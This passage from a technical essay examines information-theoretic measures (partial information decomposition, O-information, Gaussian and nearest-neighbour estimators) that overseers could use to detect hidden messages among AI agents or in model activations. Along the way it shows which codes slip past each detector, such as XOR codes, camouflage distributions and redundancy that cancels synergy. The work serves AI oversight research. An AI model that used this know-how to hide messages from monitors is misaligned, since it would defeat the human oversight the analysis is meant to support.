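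Van Santen and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this. They build a model that keeps every pairwise relationship, including the one between the sources, and is otherwise as random as possible. They define redundancy as the negative of this model's interaction information, with a minimum of zero. In the turn-taking example, the pairwise relationships determine the full distribution, so the model reproduces it and the synergy is zero. In System 1, the model keeps the public bit but loses the encryption, and the synergy is 1 bit, as it should be.

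But this definition can also miss hidden information. Suppose the second agent in System 1 sends the ordinary sum B + K instead of B XOR K. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals B, while a sum of 1 reveals nothing about B without the key, so half a bit is hidden on average. The pairwise relationships between B, K and their sum determine their joint distribution, so the model again matches the true distribution. The public bit then cancels the hidden half bit, and the synergy is zero.

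The table compares the definitions in bits of synergy. "Lowest" is the bottom of the range, and MMI is the top.

| Case | Actually hidden | Lowest | Pairwise model | BROJA | I_min | MMI | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted bit and key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| System 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| System 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Taking turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
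| System 1 with a sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

One older measure, Griffith and colleagues' common-information measure (described by Gutknecht), gets all five cases right. It counts information as redundant only if each source determines it exactly, so it is very sensitive to noise. If each agent in System 1 occasionally misreports A, they no longer share any information exactly, so the redundancy drops from 1 bit to zero and the synergy drops to almost zero. Liardi and colleagues classify the measure as discontinuous for this kind of reason. The four main definitions are all continuous, so a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in the synergy.

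### What no definition can do

These failures raise the hope that someone will find a better definition. Several theorems show that some combinations of good properties are impossible.

In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that with three or more sources, no definition that follows Williams and Beer's axioms can have both non-negative parts and the identity property. Their counterexample uses the same three bits that caused problems for secret sharing, where any two fix the third. The target has only 2 bits of entropy, so if no part is negative, at least two of the sources must overlap. But any two of the bits are independent, and the target is a relabelled copy of those two, so the identity property rules out any overlap between them.

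Matthias and colleagues showed that the identity property is needed only for independent sources. They also pointed out that the proof relies on re-encoding invariance, the assumption that relabelling a variable's values changes nothing. They consider this the hardest assumption to give up, since uncertainty shouldn't depend on the labels.

BROJA's correct answer on System 2 therefore doesn't extend to three or more sources without negative parts. An overseer looking for a secret split among three messages can accept negative parts, or use I_min or MMI and tolerate false alarms like the one in System 2. The overseer can also merge the messages into two groups and use a two-source definition. If the secret is the XOR of three random-looking bits, the first bit can be one source and the other two together can be the second. The first source alone carries no information about the secret, so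 the range of possible synergy values narrows to a single value, and every non-negative definition finds 1 bit of synergy.

The overseer may have to try many groupings, and the results may be inconsistent with each other. Van Santen and colleagues generated random distributions with three or four sources and checked whether a single non-negative decomposition could give the lowest possible synergy for all groupings at once. No such decomposition existed in 21% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution.

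A second theorem concerns targets with several components and applies even to two sources. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, so an overseer can measure a leak about a long secret one piece at a time and add up the results. Matthias and colleagues proved that redundancy can't obey such a chain rule if all parts of the decomposition are non-negative and the definition is invariant to re-encoding. A definition can have any two of these three properties.

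Their proof uses System 2 with different labels. The sources are still A and B, but the target is now the pair (A, X), where X = A XOR B. This pair contains the same information as A and B. Redundancy can be calculated by taking A and X in either order. If A comes first, there is no redundancy about A, because source B carries no information about it. Once A is known, source A adds nothing about X, so the total redundancy is zero. If X comes first, there is no redundancy about X, because neither source alone carries information about it. Once X is known, each source determines A, which gives 1 bit of redundancy. With non-negative parts, the first order therefore gives no synergy and the second gives 1 bit.

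If a detector scores a long payload piece by piece, the order of the pieces could determine whether it raises an alarm. Scoring the whole payload at once avoids this but takes more data. Shared exclusions obeys the chain rule and gives the same total in either order, but it assigns redundancy (negative, in the encrypted bit example) to sources that carry no information about the target on their own. Matthias and colleagues prove that any measure with these two properties must either assign nonzero redundancy to such sources or fail to assign full redundancy when each of two sources determines the target.

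The third theorem, which Gutknecht published in October 2026, deals with sources that someone already knows. This is the usual position of a monitor, which may have the user's prompt or the earlier conversation before it reads anything new. There are two natural ways to take this context into account:

1. Decompose the information in all the sources, including the context. Then discard whatever the context already provides and regroup the rest according to which new sources reveal it.
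2. Decompose the information in the new sources separately for each value of the context, then average the results.

Gutknecht proves that with three or more sources, the two methods can't always agree if all parts are non-negative. In the counterexample, the context C and the target T are independent fair bits. One source is the larger of the two bits and the other is the smaller. If C is 0, the larger bit equals T and the smaller is always 0, so someone who knows C can learn T only from the larger bit. If C is 1, the smaller bit equals T and the larger is always 1, so they can learn T only from the smaller bit.

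Without C, each source carries 0.311 bits about T and the two together carry 0.5 bits. Under any non-negative definition, the first method must therefore count at least 0.123 bits as redundancy between the sources. The second method finds no redundancy, because the sources never carry information in the same context. With I_min, the first method gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and therefore 0.5 bits of synergy, while the second gives zero for both.

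Gutknecht leaves open which method is right and argues that supporters of non-negative measures need to explain the difference. For a monitor that knows the context, the second method has a clear advantage in this example. In each context one source carries no information, so every non-negative definition correctly gives zero synergy. Sorting the occasions by who spoke likewise removes BROJA's false alarm in the turn-taking example. But the method needs enough data for each context separately.

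### Matching the definition to the task

One reply to these theorems is to choose a definition that suits the problem and the data, as Riedl and Rosas recommend, because they argue that none is universally preferable. Liardi and colleagues suggest first deciding what values a definition should give for independent sources. In a search for hidden messages, it should give zero synergy for agents that work independently and speak openly, which counts against I_min, MMI and shared exclusions. Liardi and colleagues also consider non-negative parts essential if the amounts are to represent information that someone could transmit. For two sources, both considerations favour BROJA.

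The choice of definition also depends on the type of target. Liardi and colleagues distinguish two views of a decomposition, known as the camel and the elephant. In the camel view, the sources jointly produce the target, as when a message and a private instruction together determine an agent's next move. In the elephant view, the sources are partial observations of a target that already exists, such as a secret. James and colleagues associate BROJA with the elephant view, so it may be better suited to finding a planted secret than to finding what caused an agent's behaviour.

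Activations are continuous, and for continuous variables MMI and BROJA give the same result if all the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number. If the target is a list of numbers, MMI can raise the same false alarm as in System 2. Researchers may have used MMI partly because BROJA was hard to calculate, but *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) now gives an exact formula for Gaussian variables, even when the target is a list. However, activations are not necessarily Gaussian.

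The choice also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Van Santen and colleagues note that the bottom of the range is the cautious choice for anyone claiming synergy, since it never goes beyond what the interaction information shows. An overseer who wants to accuse a model of hiding something should use the bottom. One who is screening many models and can investigate further should use the top, because a zero there rules out synergy under every non-negative definition. If the bottom is zero and the top is well above it, as in Systems 1 and 2, the totals can't establish whether synergy is present, and the overseer should report the whole range.

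Changing the target may be easier than settling on a definition. The dispute over Systems 1 and 2 arises because the target combines B with the unrelated bit A. If the target is B alone, the first source in each system carries no information about it, and the range of possible synergy values shrinks to a single value, which is 1 bit for System 1 and zero for System 2. A researcher who planted B can easily make this change, but an overseer who doesn't know which part of the content is secret would have to test candidate targets one at a time.

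## Do simpler multivariate measures work as well?

An overseer can avoid the dispute over definitions by using measures that don't split the information into parts such as synergy and redundancy. Several simpler measures are sums and differences of entropies, which have one accepted definition. Most of them also need no target, so an overseer can calculate them without knowing the secret. However, they give only a total or the difference between redundancy and synergy, and redundancy can cancel out the synergy in that difference.

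### Measures that use only entropies

Interaction information, the joint information minus the sum of the single informations, appeared earlier as a lower limit on synergy. With three variables, its value is the same whichever one is the target. With more variables, the formula can be extended in two ways. One keeps the target and subtracts the information each source alone carries about it. With its sign reversed, this is the redundancy-synergy index, which *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) contrasts with measures that need no target. If ten sources carry the same bit, this formula subtracts it ten times, which can outweigh any synergy. The other extension adds and subtracts the entropies of every possible group of variables. It needs no target, but Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate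 extensions of the mutual information*, point out that its sign stops being meaningful. If the last of n bits is the XOR of the others, the value alternates between −1 and +1 as n grows.

Total correlation (TC) compares the variables' separate entropies with their joint entropy:

TC = Σ H(Xi) − H(X1,…,Xn)

It is zero only if all the variables are independent. Dual total correlation (DTC) starts from the joint entropy and removes the randomness that belongs to one variable alone:

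DTC = H(X1,…,Xn) − Σ H(Xi | all the others)

What remains is the randomness that two or more variables share. Neither measure needs a target, neither can be negative, and for two variables both equal the mutual information. Rosas and colleagues named their difference the O-information:

O = TC − DTC

Positive O-information means that redundancy dominates, and negative O-information means that synergy does. If n bits are all copies of one coin toss, there is little randomness but many constraints, so TC is n − 1 and DTC is 1. If n − 1 bits are independent coin tosses and the last bit is their XOR, there is a lot of randomness but only one constraint, so TC is 1 and DTC is n − 1. Rosas and colleagues proved that these two systems have the highest and lowest O-information possible for n binary variables. For three variables, O-information is interaction information with the sign reversed.

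### How redundancy cancels synergy

In the encrypted bit example, the three variables are the message, the key and the secret. Each has 1 bit of entropy, for a total of 3, but any two determine the third, so the joint entropy is 2 and TC = 3 − 2 = 1. No variable has any randomness left once the other two are known, so DTC = 2 − 0 = 2. If three words instead all encode the same bit, their separate entropies still total 3, but the joint entropy is only 1, so TC = 3 − 1 = 2 and DTC = 1 − 0 = 1. When both systems are present and independent of each other, the total TC is the sum of their TC values, and the same holds for DTC.

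| System | Separate entropies | Joint entropy | TC | DTC | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, key and secret | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Three copies of one bit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Both side by side | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The combined system has the same O-information as six unrelated coin tosses, although it contains a perfectly hidden bit. Ordinary redundancy can therefore cancel a hidden channel's effect on O-information.

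Words in a text depend on each other a good deal. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in diffusion language models, which fill in several missing tokens at once. The total correlation of those tokens is the information lost by choosing each one independently. For example, a model that could write "New York" or "Los Angeles" might write "New Angeles". For blocks of four neighbouring tokens, the average total correlation ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 bits across four models when the text on both sides was visible, and from 2.5 to 5.5 bits when everything after the block was also missing.

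Total correlation doesn't show how much of this is redundancy, but other evidence suggests that much of it is. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* found about twice as much redundancy as synergy between the premises of an argument. There is also a mathematical reason to expect redundancy. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, proved that O-information is never negative in a Markov chain, where each variable depends directly only on the one before it. It equals the sum of the mutual informations between variables two places apart:

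O = I(X1;X3) + I(X2;X4) + … + I(Xn−2;Xn)

If each bit in a sequence matches the previous one nine times in ten, bits two places apart share 0.32 bits of information, and six consecutive bits have an O-information of 1.28. This more than cancels the effect of one encrypted bit, and a sequence of 100 such bits would cancel 31. Language is more complicated than this Markov chain, but dependence between neighbouring words also raises O-information.

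Cancellation only matters if the overseer's data contain synergy. In the encrypted example, an overseer without the key or the secret has at most two of the three variables, so all these measures are zero. The data can still contain synergy if the sender adds a check bit. For example, three word choices might carry encrypted bits and a fourth their XOR, so that the reader can tell if a paraphraser has changed one of the words. Any three of the choices look like independent coin tosses, but the four together have an O-information of −2. An overseer who knew which words to compare could find this pattern without the key.

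### Two systems with identical entropies

An overseer who looks at several of these measures together can still miss what the balance conceals. James and Crutchfield (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, constructed two systems that show why. Each system has three two-bit variables, which could be messages from three agents.

- **Dyadic system:** Each pair of agents has one random bit in common, which the third agent doesn't have. All the relationships are between pairs.
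- **Triadic system:** All three agents repeat one public bit. Their other bits form an XOR triple, so any two of these look unrelated but together they determine the third.

In both systems, each message has 2 bits of entropy, any two messages together have 3, and all three together also have 3. Any measure that only adds and subtracts these entropies therefore has the same value in both systems. TC and DTC are both 3 bits, and interaction information and O-information are both zero. The triadic system is the last row of the table above, with the six bits grouped into three variables.

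A detector that uses only the entropies of whole messages and groups of messages therefore cannot tell the two systems apart. More data would not help, and neither would comparing with past behaviour, since agents could switch from the dyadic system to the triadic one without changing any of these entropies.

James and Crutchfield surveyed more than two dozen measures, and only five could distinguish the systems. Partial information decomposition was one of the five, but it is useful here only with a suitable definition. With one agent's message as the target, BROJA gives 2 bits of unique information for the dyadic system, and 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy for the triadic one. I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for both, as it did for Systems 1 and 2.

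The overseer can also split the messages into separate bits and examine small groups. The O-information of all six bits is still zero in both systems, but that of the three XOR bits alone is −1. However, the overseer has to know how to split the messages, and the number of groups grows quickly (100 bits contain 161,700 triples). A sender can also spread the pattern over more bits. James and Crutchfield replace each bit of an XOR triple with two random-looking bits whose XOR is the original, so the pattern appears only when all six are examined together. They also describe a four-variable "dyadic camouflage" distribution that, when mixed with a four-way XOR pattern, makes the entropies look as though only pairs were related.

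One of the survey's successful measures, connected information, needs no target. It compares the true distribution with the same kind of pairwise model that Van Santen and colleagues use. The drop in entropy from that model to the true distribution is the dependence that pairs can't explain. It is zero for the dyadic system and 1 bit for the triadic one. Since it can't be negative, redundancy can't cancel it. However, it misses the encrypted sum B + K.

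A positive score does not prove that there is a hidden message either, because ordinary writing also contains such three-way relationships. Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2015), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*, illustrate them with "cell" and "wax", which together suggest bees much more strongly than either word does alone. In the texts they analysed, the chance of finding a word at a given place depended on pairs of nearby words as well as on single ones.

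### Screening against a baseline

The main argument for O-information is practical, since it requires only 2n + 1 entropies for n variables, or 21 for ten. A full decomposition has 7,579 parts for five sources and nearly eight million for six, and Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more. They accept O-information as a manageable summary of large systems when the net balance of redundancy and synergy is enough, and defend decomposition mainly as a vocabulary for describing precisely what such summaries measure. The small number of entropies can be misleading, however, because the joint entropy of many variables is hard to estimate.

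Negative O-information is not by itself a reason for suspicion. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi and colleagues drew probability distributions at random and found that synergy became more dominant as they added variables. With eight Gaussian variables, they needed more than 1,000 draws to find one system with positive O-information. Nobody knows whether synergy dominates large real systems as strongly as random ones. A value of −5 could be normal for one set of activations and very unusual for another, so the overseer needs a baseline, such as the value for the same model on similar tasks before an update.

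A baseline also reduces the problem of cancellation. O-information adds up over independent parts, so adding an XOR triple lowers it by 1 bit whether it started at 0 or 30. The drop only has to stand out from the ordinary variation between topics and tasks, but in long texts that variation may be much larger than 1 bit.

Even a clear drop in O-information is ambiguous, because it falls by 1 both when an XOR triple appears and when three copies of a bit disappear. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend also reporting the total strength of the relationships, for example with S-information (TC + DTC). S-information rises by 3 in the first case and falls by 3 in the second.

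They also recommend calculating values for individual variables rather than one global number. One such value is the change in O-information when a variable is added to the rest. In the six-bit system from the table, this change is −1 for each bit of the XOR triple and +1 for each copy, so the synergy is visible even though the total is zero. In the triadic system, it is zero for every message because each message contains one bit of each kind. For screening one text at a time, *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (2021) provides a version that scores single patterns, but the scores still require knowing the underlying probabilities.

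O-information can also be insensitive to changes in a system. In *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025) found that it sometimes barely changed when they varied how strongly the noise in simple simulated systems was correlated. They also consider it poorly suited to systems that evolve over time, because it doesn't separate relationships that persist from those that arise as the system changes. This limitation matters for conversations between agents, which also evolve over time.

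An overseer could use O-information this way to choose which models or groups of agents to examine more closely. Neither a changed nor an unchanged value would establish whether they were hiding anything.

### Uses on language models so far

No one appears to have published measurements of O-information for more than three variables in a language model's text or activations, or tests of it on hidden messages. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* found synergy in attention heads using a decomposition of pairs of heads over time.

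The closest case is *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026), which calculated interaction information for triples of attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. It used 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and recorded only which tokens each head attended to most. Interaction information was negative for every triple, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

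The numbers don't support that conclusion. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads shared 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the maximum measurable with 500 examples. A pair reaches this maximum whenever each head produces a different output on every example. Either head's output then identifies the example, and therefore the other head's output, so even unrelated heads look like perfect copies.

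*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) used O-information to follow the training of a different kind of model, a small network with 250 neurons in its hidden layer. The paper studied grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has memorised its training data. It sorted the neurons into groups and searched combinations of up to ten groups for the lowest and highest O-information, instead of relying on one value for the whole layer.

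*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (2025) applied O-information to the output scores of tensor networks, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics. When the task was classifying pictures of clothing, the scores shifted sharply towards redundancy as grokking occurred. On a second task, with hyperspectral images, the change was gradual and the O-information stayed negative throughout. A fixed threshold at zero would have missed this second transition, but comparing the model with itself earlier in training could still have detected it.

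## Can synergy be estimated from text and activations?

The examples so far used known probabilities, but a researcher with real text or activations must estimate from a finite sample what each source and each combination of sources reveals about the target. This is easy for three binary variables. If a secret bit, a key bit and a word choice are unrelated, the synergy estimated from 1,000 texts will be below 0.003 bits about 95% of the time, so a real one-bit channel would be clearly visible. Estimation gets hard when there are more sources, when nobody knows which words matter, or when the variables can take many values.

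### The number of parts

| Sources | Parts in the decomposition | Mutual informations that data can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

Each part stands for a list of groups of sources, where each group provides the same information and no group contains another. In Rauh's scheme with three shares, the list is "A with B, B with C, or C with A". Liardi and colleagues note that the number of lists grows with the Dedekind numbers. Seven sources would give about 2.4 trillion. The number of mutual informations grows much more slowly, so more of the answer depends on the definition as sources are added.

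In practice, researchers merge the parts. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (Barà, Antonacci and colleagues, 2024) reduces the 18 parts for three sources to five: one redundancy, one synergy and a unique part for each source. Rauh's secret then correctly counts as synergy. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) either sorts synergy by how many sources it requires, which gives four numbers for five sources, or adds it up into one total. A total could be enough to flag a possible hidden message, but it doesn't identify the words that carry it.

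### The search for the right words

Suppose a text has 200 places where the writer can choose between two synonyms, and the secret bit is the XOR of five of these choices. The 200 choices form 1,313,400 sets of three and about 2.5 billion sets of five. Any four of the five relevant choices look random and unrelated to the secret, just as four irrelevant choices would. An overseer therefore can't find the right five by starting with a promising pair and adding to it.

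If the code never fails, an overseer who knows the secret in each text can find the set without the search. There are 200 unknowns, which are whether each of the 200 choices belongs to the set. Each text gives one equation in these unknowns, and slightly more than 200 texts are usually enough to solve for all of them.

This shortcut fails when the data contain errors. Suppose a paraphraser or the model's own mistake makes the XOR differ from the secret in one text in five. Solving the equations means adding them together, which compounds the errors. The sum of two equations is wrong 32% of the time, and the sum of eight is wrong 49% of the time, which is hardly better than a guess. Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise. No published algorithm solves it efficiently when the hidden set can be large, and some encryption schemes rely on its difficulty.

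The main limit is computation rather than data. In 1,000 texts, the right set would match the secret about 800 times, while the best of 2.5 billion wrong sets would match it about 600 times by chance. A computer can test 2.5 billion sets, but if the code uses ten choices, there are about 22 million billion. Better algorithms reduce the work, but it still rises steeply with the size of the set.

Real text is also harder to work with than this example, because the 57th word of one text need not correspond to the 57th word of another. The overseer has to decide which choices in different texts count as the same before searching.

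### False synergy in small samples

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each combination of values occurs and treat the frequencies as probabilities. This overstates the information, because chance differences between the counts look like real relationships. For a source with *a* values, a target with *m* values and *N* samples, the excess is about (*a* − 1)(*m* − 1)/(2*N*) nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits.

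Two sources with k values each have k² joint values, so their joint information has a much larger excess than either single one. Subtracting the excesses of the two single informations gives the error in interaction information:

(k² − 1)(m − 1)/(2N) − 2(k − 1)(m − 1)/(2N) = (k − 1)²(m − 1)/(2N)

For example, suppose a researcher sorts words into 32 categories and compares two words with a binary secret in 10,000 texts. Then k = 32, m = 2 and N = 10,000, and the error is 961/20,000 = 0.048 nats, or about 0.07 bits. This error appears as false synergy even if the words have nothing to do with the secret. Switching between non-negative definitions of synergy doesn't remove it, because synergy is at least as large as interaction information under all of them.

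Estimating synergy from raw vocabularies is impractical. With 50,000 possible tokens in each position, it would take about 180 billion texts to bring the error below 0.01 bits. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common words is too large for 10,000 texts. Almost every pair of words then occurs only once, so the pair appears to determine the secret perfectly, while each single word occurs about ten times and appears to reveal little. This creates more than 0.8 bits of false synergy out of a possible 1 bit. If single values also rarely repeat, the error becomes false redundancy, as in Bouchaffra's measurements of attention heads.

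Repeating the measurement on new texts does not reveal the error. In the example with 32 categories, the false synergy would be about 0.07 bits each time, varying by only about 0.003 bits. *An Approximation Scheme for Multivariate Information based on Partial Information Decomposition* (2020) also found a bias larger than the standard deviation in simulations with relatively few samples. Terms involving fewer sources had less bias.

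### Shuffled data as a baseline

The usual remedy is to estimate synergy on data that contain no relationship. The researcher randomly reassigns the secrets among the texts, recalculates the synergy, and repeats this many times. The average of these values estimates the bias, and their spread shows how far the value from the original data must exceed that average to be convincing. With 32 categories, this test could detect real synergy of 0.01 bits, even though the bias is seven times as large.

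The shuffled average works better as a threshold than as a correction. If the two words determine the secret, each pair of words occurs with only one value of the secret, so counting hardly overestimates the joint information. Subtracting the shuffled average would then make the estimate about 0.07 bits too low.

Barà and colleagues tested each part of their decomposition separately for each value of the target, using 1,000 shuffles per test. They ran many tests, so they made the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number. With six sources and a binary target, the same rule would require more than 300 million shuffles. Even with two sources, the redundancy in an XOR code sometimes appeared significant, although its true value was zero.

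Reassigning the secrets also destroys any information that a source openly carries. To test only the combination, a researcher can instead shuffle one source among texts that have the same secret. This preserves each source's own relationship with the secret but breaks the link between the two sources. A difference from this baseline could still come from ordinary language rather than a code.

*Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes how to reduce bias with this kind of shuffle. The method adds and subtracts terms that cancel out with unlimited data but have similar errors in a small sample. It works well when the sources are only weakly correlated for a given value of the target, as neurons recorded at the same time often are. In an ideal hidden message, the two sources, the message and the key, are strongly correlated because for a given secret the message determines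 the key exactly.

Continuous data have the same bias. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* applied its formula to brain scans of people looking at pictures, with the left and right halves of one visual area as sources and part of another area as the target. Each source had about 1,000 to 1,600 measurement points, and each person saw roughly 9,000 to 10,000 pictures. Average synergy fell from 73.4 to 23.6 bits after bias correction, so about two thirds of the apparent synergy came from the limited sample. In shuffled data, the bias was worse for synergy than for the other parts of the decomposition.

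The correction used resampling methods from *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026). These methods repeat the estimate many times, which is practical because the exact formula is fast. The main analysis took 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for an earlier method.

The formula also needs a minimum number of samples. To calculate the synergy between two layers with 4,096 activations each about a single number, a researcher would need more than 8,193 texts, or would have to compress the activations or regularise the estimates first. The result would still be inaccurate with only the minimum number of texts.

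### The limit on certifying large amounts

A more cautious overseer might want a guarantee, such as "this text carries at least 50 bits about the secret". McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the available guarantees are weak. If a method gives a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time for any data distribution, then with N samples (at least 50), the bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time.

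For 10,000 samples, this limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes that the sample size has to grow exponentially with the mutual information.

The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. If no value occurs twice in N samples, you can't tell from the data whether the variable has somewhat more than N² equally likely values or vastly more. In the first case its entropy is only about 2 ln N nats, so a lower bound on entropy that must hold in both cases can't be much higher than that.

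This limit matters for long payloads, but a one-bit secret is far below it. Researchers can also get around the limit by making assumptions about the data. If they assume the data are Gaussian, for example, a modest sample may support a much larger estimate, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being correct.

Synergy is also hard to estimate because calculating it involves subtraction. Many neural estimators train a network to maximize a lower bound on mutual information. For the two agents who take turns stating a fair bit, the interaction information is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Suppose the estimator gives lower bounds of 0.9 bits for the pair and 0.3 bits for each agent. All three are valid lower bounds, but subtracting them gives an interaction information of 0.3 bits, when the true value is 0. Bounds of 0.6 bits for the pair and 0.5 bits for each agent would give −0.4 bits.

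A valid lower bound on interaction information needs a lower bound for the pair of sources and an upper bound for each source alone. The upper bounds are harder to get, because a network may fail to extract information that a message contains. One alternative is to measure only what a particular network can extract. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, each with its own upper bound. In their synthetic experiments, this did better than existing lower-bound methods, but they note that the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

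### Estimators for continuous data

Activations are continuous, so counting requires sorting them into bins. Barà and colleagues avoid binning by using distances between samples. For each sample, their method finds the fifth-nearest neighbour with the same target value, then counts how many samples are at least as close, whatever their target value. If few samples with other target values are that close, the sources carry a lot of information about the target. The method makes similar counts for each source separately and then applies I_min.

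The researchers tested the method on an XOR code, in which the target shows whether two random numbers have the same sign. With only 300 samples, the estimates followed the true values closely as they varied how often one of the numbers was positive. The bias was most visible in the total information and the synergy, and it grew considerably in a related test with a third source. The method also sometimes failed when one value of the target was rare, as would often be the case for an overseer studying rare misbehaviour.

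Gaussian estimators need only the variances and covariances of the variables, so they can handle many more sources. Lyu and colleagues tested theirs on five sources. Two of them hide a random number, with a mask added to it in one and subtracted from it in the other, and a little noise in each. Adding the two sources cancels the mask. The other three hide a second number in a similar way, and the masks cancel only when all three are added.

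With 1,000 samples, the average estimate of each quantity was within about 0.003 bits of its true value. The method also found the right sources. The masked pair had 4.5 bits of synergy, more than ten times as much as any other pair, and the right group of three stood out from the other nine groups. Calculating the total synergy took less than a second for 300 sources, but breaking it down by the number of sources involved took too long with 15. Some amounts in this breakdown can be negative, and in the test the synergy that requires all five sources was −1.3 bits.

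Their comparison also shows that the choice of definition affects results on continuous data. When two sources were noisy copies of the same number, MMI gave about 0.27 bits of synergy, because averaging two copies reduces the noise. The definition that Lyu and colleagues use gave zero. A model's activations may well contain many noisy copies of the same quantity, so they could show synergy under MMI even if they contain no code.

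*A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* extends the idea behind BROJA to several targets. Liardi and colleagues take the total information and subtract the minimum compatible with the relationship between each source and each target. The remainder depends on combinations of variables and, unlike O-information, doesn't let redundancy cancel synergy. With 10,000 samples, the error in the subtracted part was below 1% for every system size they tested. They then applied the method to brain recordings, in groups of 2 to 11 signals. But a small error in the subtracted part can be a large error in the remainder. If synergy makes up 2% of the total, a 1% error in the subtracted part is about half as large as the synergy.

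Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, try to transform non-Gaussian data so that Gaussian formulas apply. For each source and for the target, they train a normalizing flow, a neural network whose output can be converted back into its input. The flows reshape the variables until each source looks jointly Gaussian with the target. Because the reshaping is reversible, it doesn't change the mutual information.

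To test this, they distorted Gaussian data whose true synergy was known and tried to recover that synergy. The table shows how much of it their method found, and how much a Gaussian formula found when applied directly to a million distorted samples.

| Dimensions of source 1, source 2 and target | With flows | Gaussian formula alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 61% | 11% |
| 10, 5, 2 | 78% | 28% |
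| 30, 10, 2 | 68% | 76% |
| 100, 60, 2 | 44% | 23% |

The flows helped in three of the four cases but always underestimated the synergy. In another test, where the target was discrete and all the information was synergistic, the flow-based estimates captured a little over half of the synergy and included some redundancy that wasn't there. Zhao and colleagues describe synergy as the hardest part to estimate and warn that errors could increase with more complex data or fewer samples.

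### Why Gaussian estimators miss an XOR code

The masks in the test by Lyu and colleagues cancel by addition, which covariances can detect. XOR is different. Write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, so that XOR becomes multiplication. Let X1 and X2 be independent random signs and let Y = X1·X2. All three variables average zero, so the covariance of any two is the average of their product:

- X1 and X2 are independent, so their covariance is 0.
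- X1·Y = X1²·X2 = X2, which averages 0.
- X2·Y = X1·X2² = X1, which also averages 0.

Every covariance is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so a Gaussian estimate of the information that X1 and X2 carry about Y converges to zero as the data grows. The true value is one bit, all of it synergy, because X1 and X2 together determine Y completely.

The estimator still misses the synergy when the code is leaky. With the lopsided key from the first example, the message correlates with the secret, but the key still has no covariance with either of them. The estimator therefore detects only the leak, and its synergy estimate is zero, although the true amount is 0.47 bits.

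Flows don't help with a code of this kind either. If two variables are independent, they stay independent when each is transformed separately, so their covariances are still zero when the Gaussian formula is applied. The Gaussian copula, a simpler way to reshape each variable, has the same limitation. Liardi and colleagues used it for non-Gaussian data, and Lyu and colleagues suggest it as an extension. The system labelled XOR in the scalable estimator's tests was a Gaussian analogue whose synergy is visible in the covariances.

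Adding the product X1·X2 as an extra variable would reveal the code, since the product equals Y, but the researcher has to know which variables to multiply. For 200 word choices there are 19,900 products of two and 2.5 billion products of five, which brings back the search problem.

The nearest-neighbour method detects the XOR of two signs, because samples with the same target value lie in the same quadrants of the plane. But it relies on distances, its bias grows as variables are added, and it has been tested only on a few variables. The estimators discussed here that scale to hundreds of variables cannot detect XOR, the simplest hidden code.

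### What is feasible now

Estimation is practical when there are two or three sources, the target is known and each variable has only a few values. Suppose researchers train a model to hide one bit whenever its prompt contains a password, and they suspect that a particular word choice carries the bit. They can record the bit, the key and the word choice in 10,000 texts. If they sort the keys and the word choices into four categories each, the estimate's bias is less than 0.001 bits, and they can check whether a small excess is real by comparing it with estimates from shuffled data.

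The categories have to preserve the code. Grouping words by meaning shrinks the vocabulary, but it puts "begin" and "start" in the same category and erases any message hidden in the choice between them. For activations, the researchers can compress each source to one or two numbers and use nearest neighbours, but the compression might discard the code in the same way. An overseer who already suspects a particular channel can choose categories that preserve it, but one searching for an unknown code has to guess.

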